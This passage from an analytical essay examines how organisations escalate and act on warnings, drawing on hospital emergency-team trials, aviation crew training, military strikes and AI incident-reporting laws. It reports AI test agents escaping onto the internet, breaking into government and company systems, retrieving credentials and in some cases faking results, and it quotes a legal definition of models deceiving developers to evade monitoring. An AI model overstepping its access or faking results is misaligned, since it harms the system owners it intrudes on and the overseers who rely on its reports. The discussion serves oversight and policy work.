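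The 30% may understate how often staff sought help. It leaves out patients whom an early call kept out of intensive care, so the true rate of calling was probably higher. *Evaluating processes of care and outcomes of children in hospital (EPOCH)*, the protocol for a later trial, notes that about 90% of patients who met the criteria were referred to intensive care doctors in both groups of hospitals. If that is right, staff did escalate, but mostly by the old route, and we can't tell from the trial whether they did so early enough.

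The null result is also weaker evidence against medical emergency teams than it appears. Chrysochoou and Gunn (2006), in *Demonstrating the benefit of medical emergency teams (MET) proves more difficult than anticipated*, think the most likely explanation is that the trial was too small. Its designers planned to detect a 30% reduction in bad outcomes, but the observed difference was about 9%. Bad outcomes were rarer than expected and hospitals varied more, so detecting a 30% reduction would have required more than 100 hospitals.

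Preparation may matter a good deal. *Effect of the medical emergency team on long-term mortality following major surgery* describes a hospital that spent 12 months preparing staff, compared with four in MERIT. Staff there made 48.7 calls per 1,000 surgical patients, more than five times MERIT's rate, and long-term mortality was lower. *Medical emergency teams are associated with reduced mortality* reports a similar association across a city's hospital network. But neither study was randomised, and in MERIT, cardiac arrests and unexpected deaths fell over the study period for the two groups combined. Hospitals that only compare death rates before and after introducing a team may therefore credit it with improvements that would have happened anyway.

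A company or military command that copies this idea should expect people to underuse the new route at first. It should count how often the criteria are met and nobody calls, and how often they are met when nothing is wrong. The EPOCH protocol points out that MERIT left the second number unknown, so we don't know how many needless calls there would have been if people had called every time the criteria were met.

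The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large AI developers to give employees a second way to raise a warning, by reporting anonymously inside the company that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The law also protects employees who go to the state's attorney general or a federal authority. These channels suit a concern that has built up over weeks. They would probably have helped less in May, when an OpenAI team noticed agents reaching the open internet but, by the company's account, nobody yet understood the wider implications.

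### Authority to call a halt

A second route for the alert still leaves the decision with someone else. Junior staff who have the authority to stop the activity can do so without first passing the alert on, at least for the first few minutes.

Airlines began training crews to escalate warnings after crashes in which a junior officer had seen the danger. In December 1978, a United Airlines DC-8 circled near Portland, Oregon, while the captain dealt with a landing-gear problem. The flight engineer mentioned that fuel was running low but didn't insist. The plane ran out of fuel and crashed, and ten people died. American investigators recommended assertiveness training for junior crew, and airlines developed what they now call crew resource management. It teaches captains to ask for objections and junior officers to raise them in steps. A first officer might state a fact about the fuel, then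 a concern, then a proposed action, and take control only if the captain still does not respond.

Trained crews generally communicate better in simulators. The number of crashes the training has prevented is much harder to estimate, because crashes are rare and aircraft and navigation improved over the same decades. Cockpits are also an easy case in one respect, because both pilots can look at the same fuel gauge, while the Uruzgan screeners and the commander on the ground had no shared view of the situation to discuss.

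Juniors who have the power to halt work will sometimes stop things that should have continued. Organisations can limit this by separating the power to pause from the power to cancel. A responder might be able to freeze a test for an hour, after which a more senior person has to extend the pause or end it. MERIT suggests that too few halts will be the harder problem. Someone who stops an expensive test unnecessarily and meets with disapproval will hesitate the next time, and so will everyone who heard about it.

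### The original evidence, and reading it back

People who receive a warning can judge it better if they see the original evidence as well as a summary. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. A briefing prepared for Gallagher eight days later also said there was no evidence of this. But in a statement published at the end of the month and quoted by IT-Online, OpenAI listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved.

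OpenAI had offered to supply supporting evidence. If it had attached the relevant part of the agent's transcript to the first email, Services Australia could have checked the summary instead of relying on it. That might have changed the "low" rating, although the agency was also examining its own logs by then.

Attaching evidence to an alert is not always practical or safe. Transcripts can be long and may contain working instructions for an attack, which nobody should send to a public inbox. Classified video can't go to everyone who might need it, and a commander listening to a radio can't watch it. In these cases, the sender can at least quote the observer's exact words and keep any comment separate.

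Read-back requires the least effort of these rules. The recipient repeats the message and the sender confirms or corrects it, as pilots and air traffic controllers do with clearances. In Kunduz, nobody read back the coordinates that the gunship's officer radioed to headquarters. A read-back would at least have shown him whether anyone had written them down.

A read-back, in which the recipient repeats a message to the sender, only protects the last handover. If the controller at Uruzgan had repeated "two possible children" to the drone pilot, the pilot would have confirmed it, since those were his words. The screeners, who had reported two children without the "possible", would not have heard the exchange. Catching changes made along the relay requires sending the decision-maker's version back to the person who first saw the problem. That takes an open channel and perhaps 20 seconds. There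 is usually time for this during a three-hour surveillance, but there may not be in the last minute before a launch. People can also repeat words without taking them in, so it is better for recipients to state what they will do about the message.

### A recorded reason for every override

If a decision-maker can dismiss a warning with one click, nobody can later tell whether the person considered it. An override record requires a name, a time and a sentence of explanation, which slows people down slightly and leaves evidence for investigators. For Minab, such a record would show whether commanders dismissed the warnings one by one or all at once. OpenAI has disclosed that on-call staff let its hacking test continue on 27 June but has published little about their reasons.

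The main support for this rule is that investigators have repeatedly been unable to establish who dismissed which warnings, and why. This doesn't show that writing a reason leads to better decisions. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the AI evaluation organisation METR documented 44 incidents in which AI agents acted against their users' intentions. It has made the related request that companies log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. Override records would show those researchers what staff thought before anyone knew the outcome.

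If 600 targets carry a warning and each explanation takes a minute to write, the records take ten hours. People in a hurry will paste the same sentence 600 times, although a supervisor who sees this will at least know that nobody looked at the records individually. A more serious drawback is that courts can demand such documents, and the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs are trying to obtain documents of this kind. Staff who expect that may write as little as possible, or halt everything to protect themselves.

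### Deadlines and the default

The rules so far assume that somebody responds. A default action applies if nobody does, or if people are still arguing when time runs out.

Suppose an alert is true with probability *p*. Continuing through a real danger does harm *H* that a pause would have prevented, and pausing costs *C* whether or not the alert is true. Continuing then has an expected cost of *pH*, so it is better to pause when

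*pH* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C*/*H*

With invented numbers, suppose pausing a software test for half an hour costs $10,000 in idle computers and salaries, while agents escaping from the test would do $10 million of damage. Pausing is then worthwhile whenever *p* exceeds 0.1%. In the last chapter's example, 0.9% of the unfiltered monitor's alerts were true, which is well above that threshold. The expected harm per alert is $90,000, nine times the cost of the pause, even though more than 99% of the pauses would be unnecessary.

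But that monitor produced about 2,020 alerts a day, and a company that paused a whole test for each one would never finish any. The solution is to make *C* smaller. For an ordinary alert, the company could freeze only the session that triggered it, at a cost of a few dollars, and stop the whole test only if there were signs that agents had found a shared way out.

The formula also assumes that whoever decides counts all of *H*. OpenAI paid for its idle computers, but Hugging Face and Services Australia had to deal with the break-ins. If a company counts only a tenth of the harm, its threshold rises from 0.1% to 1%, and the same 0.9% alert no longer justifies a pause. This can happen even if the company isn't callous, because a responder who has been hearing all week about a delayed project knows exactly how much a pause would add to the delay but has only a vague idea of what it might prevent.

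Pausing a test when nobody answers an alert gives a team that wants its results a reason to respond quickly. If the test continued by default, the team would lose nothing by ignoring the alert. OpenAI's 30-minute rule creates this incentive, provided that acknowledging a page doesn't count as answering it.

The arithmetic is the same for a force under fire, but *C* is now measured in lives. Say there is a chance *q* that troops will need the aircraft during the pause and that *L* of them will die without it, so that *C* = *qL*. If 30 people would die in a hospital, and there is a 20% chance of losing ten soldiers, then *C* is two lives and the commander should pause at any *p* above about 7%. A telephone call from the hospital is far better evidence than that. But a commander who is 90% sure that 40 soldiers will die without covering fire puts *C* at 36 lives, and then even certainty that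 the building is a hospital would not satisfy the formula. (The law of war would still forbid deliberately attacking a hospital that has kept its protection, whatever the sum comes to.)

Someone who is wrong about the target is often wrong about *C* for the same reason. The commanders at Kunduz and Uruzgan both overestimated the danger to their troops. It therefore helps to have someone check that danger separately from the warning about civilians. The day staff at Kandahar did roughly this when they asked how far the Uruzgan vehicles were from the troops.

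Pausing automatically when nobody answers a warning is a bad idea in a firefight, where the most likely reason for silence is a broken radio. A rule that stopped covering fire whenever communications failed would kill soldiers, and an enemy could trigger it by jamming. Planned strikes on fixed sites are different, because the building will usually still be there tomorrow. For those, an unanswered warning could hold the strike until someone clears it, at the risk that whatever is inside moves away.

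Nuclear warning turns the problem around. The alert is about an incoming attack, and the question is whether to launch before it lands. Let *B* be what a country would save by launching in time if the attack is real, and *W* the harm of starting a nuclear war by mistake. Launching makes sense only if

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*W*

If *W* is 100 times *B*, *p* has to be above 99%. People who believe that a prompt launch would save much of the country would choose a larger *B*, but even if *B* equaled *W*, *p* would have to exceed 50%. None of the four threat assessment conferences of 1979 and 1980 involved a real attack, and no one has ever observed a true alert that could be used to estimate *p*. Running out of time doesn't raise *p*, so an unanswered alert should never lead to a launch. For reversible steps, such as starting the bombers' engines, *C* is small enough to justify acting on very weak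 evidence.

### When AI developers must tell outsiders

A company's default action for unanswered alerts can make up for some of the harm that the company leaves out of its calculations. Legislators have begun to set their own deadlines to address harm to outsiders.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to companies that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. New York's amended law, Senate *S. 8828*, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to IRMI, an insurance and risk publisher. The EU's AI Act sets duties for providers of general-purpose models that pose what it calls systemic risk.

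| Law | What starts the clock | Deadline | Who must be told |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Discovering a critical safety incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York, RAISE Act | Determining that such an incident has occurred, or learning enough for a reasonable belief that it has | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| EU, AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident | "Without undue delay" | AI Office |

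Both state laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. In that case, the company must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The EU's voluntary code of practice gives signatories deadlines for a first report that depend on the type of harm, counted from when they learn that their model was involved. They have two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm, such as harm to someone's health.

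In practice, New York's reporting deadline starts running sooner than California's. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes California as requiring a report only when an incident has definitely taken place, which gives a company some reason to leave its investigation unfinished. New York's "reasonable belief" standard is closer to what Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that he called the company's response "not good enough" and said it is "better to inform, even with partial information". Some early reports will be wrong, and New York lets companies amend them.

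New York law requires large developers, defined as those with revenue above $500 million a year, to name three people and the order in which officials should contact them. The fine for failing to report is at most $1 million for a first violation. Services Australia had the opposite need, for a contact whom a developer could reach.

### The gap for unreleased models

None of these laws clearly required OpenAI to tell anyone about the Medicare portal. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that in Europe, the duties in Article 55 apply once a model is on the market, and the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack never reached the market. A regulator might still be able to act on that attack, because some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on the market. The agent at Medicare ran only on an internal model,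 so Article 55 would be harder to apply to that incident.

The American state laws do cover unreleased models. Large developers must even send the state regular summaries of any assessments of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The difficulty there is what counts as an incident. Both laws use the same four definitions:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
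- a catastrophic risk comes about, meaning more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or over $1 billion in damage
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

An agent that copies files from a government server without hurting anyone meets none of the first three. The fourth might cover the Hugging Face attack, because some agents faked results, but a company could argue for a long time about what "materially" means. If the Medicare break-in had qualified, a deadline counted from 12 August would have fallen on 15 August under New York's rule and 27 August under California's, two to four weeks before OpenAI sent its email.

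Even then, the report would have gone to a US state office. These two laws don't require a developer to tell the owner of the system its agent broke into, although New York's office may pass reports on to other government bodies.

One fix would be to define an incident by what the agent did, count any unauthorised access to someone else's system, and require notice to the owner. OpenAI's four Australian cases show how hard it would be to decide which access was unauthorised. At Medicare, an agent ran commands on the server. Agents also used an exposed key to query a Victorian health agency's reporting system, and OpenAI says it is unclear how much of what they retrieved was meant to be accessible. At a crime statistics bureau, a model retrieved logs and settings through a public mapping tool whose web page gives credentials to every visitor. At a national health institute, agents tried and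 failed to bypass access controls, and downloaded data that appears to have been public.

A rule that covered all four cases would produce many reports of trivial trespasses, since OpenAI found these cases in a review of billions of runs. A rule that covered only the first would leave the company to judge how serious the others were, using evidence the owners couldn't see. Reporting all four to the owners, and only the first to a regulator, seems a reasonable compromise, because the owners know best what was supposed to be private and a short message takes little effort.

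Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting and that it now notifies affected parties immediately. A government email that Information Age quotes, citing news reports, describes a separate OpenAI promise to publish incidents within six business days if they are ready for disclosure, or within 12 if they need a minor investigation. OpenAI set these rules itself and can change them. Australia's government is considering dedicated AI safety legislation for 2027.
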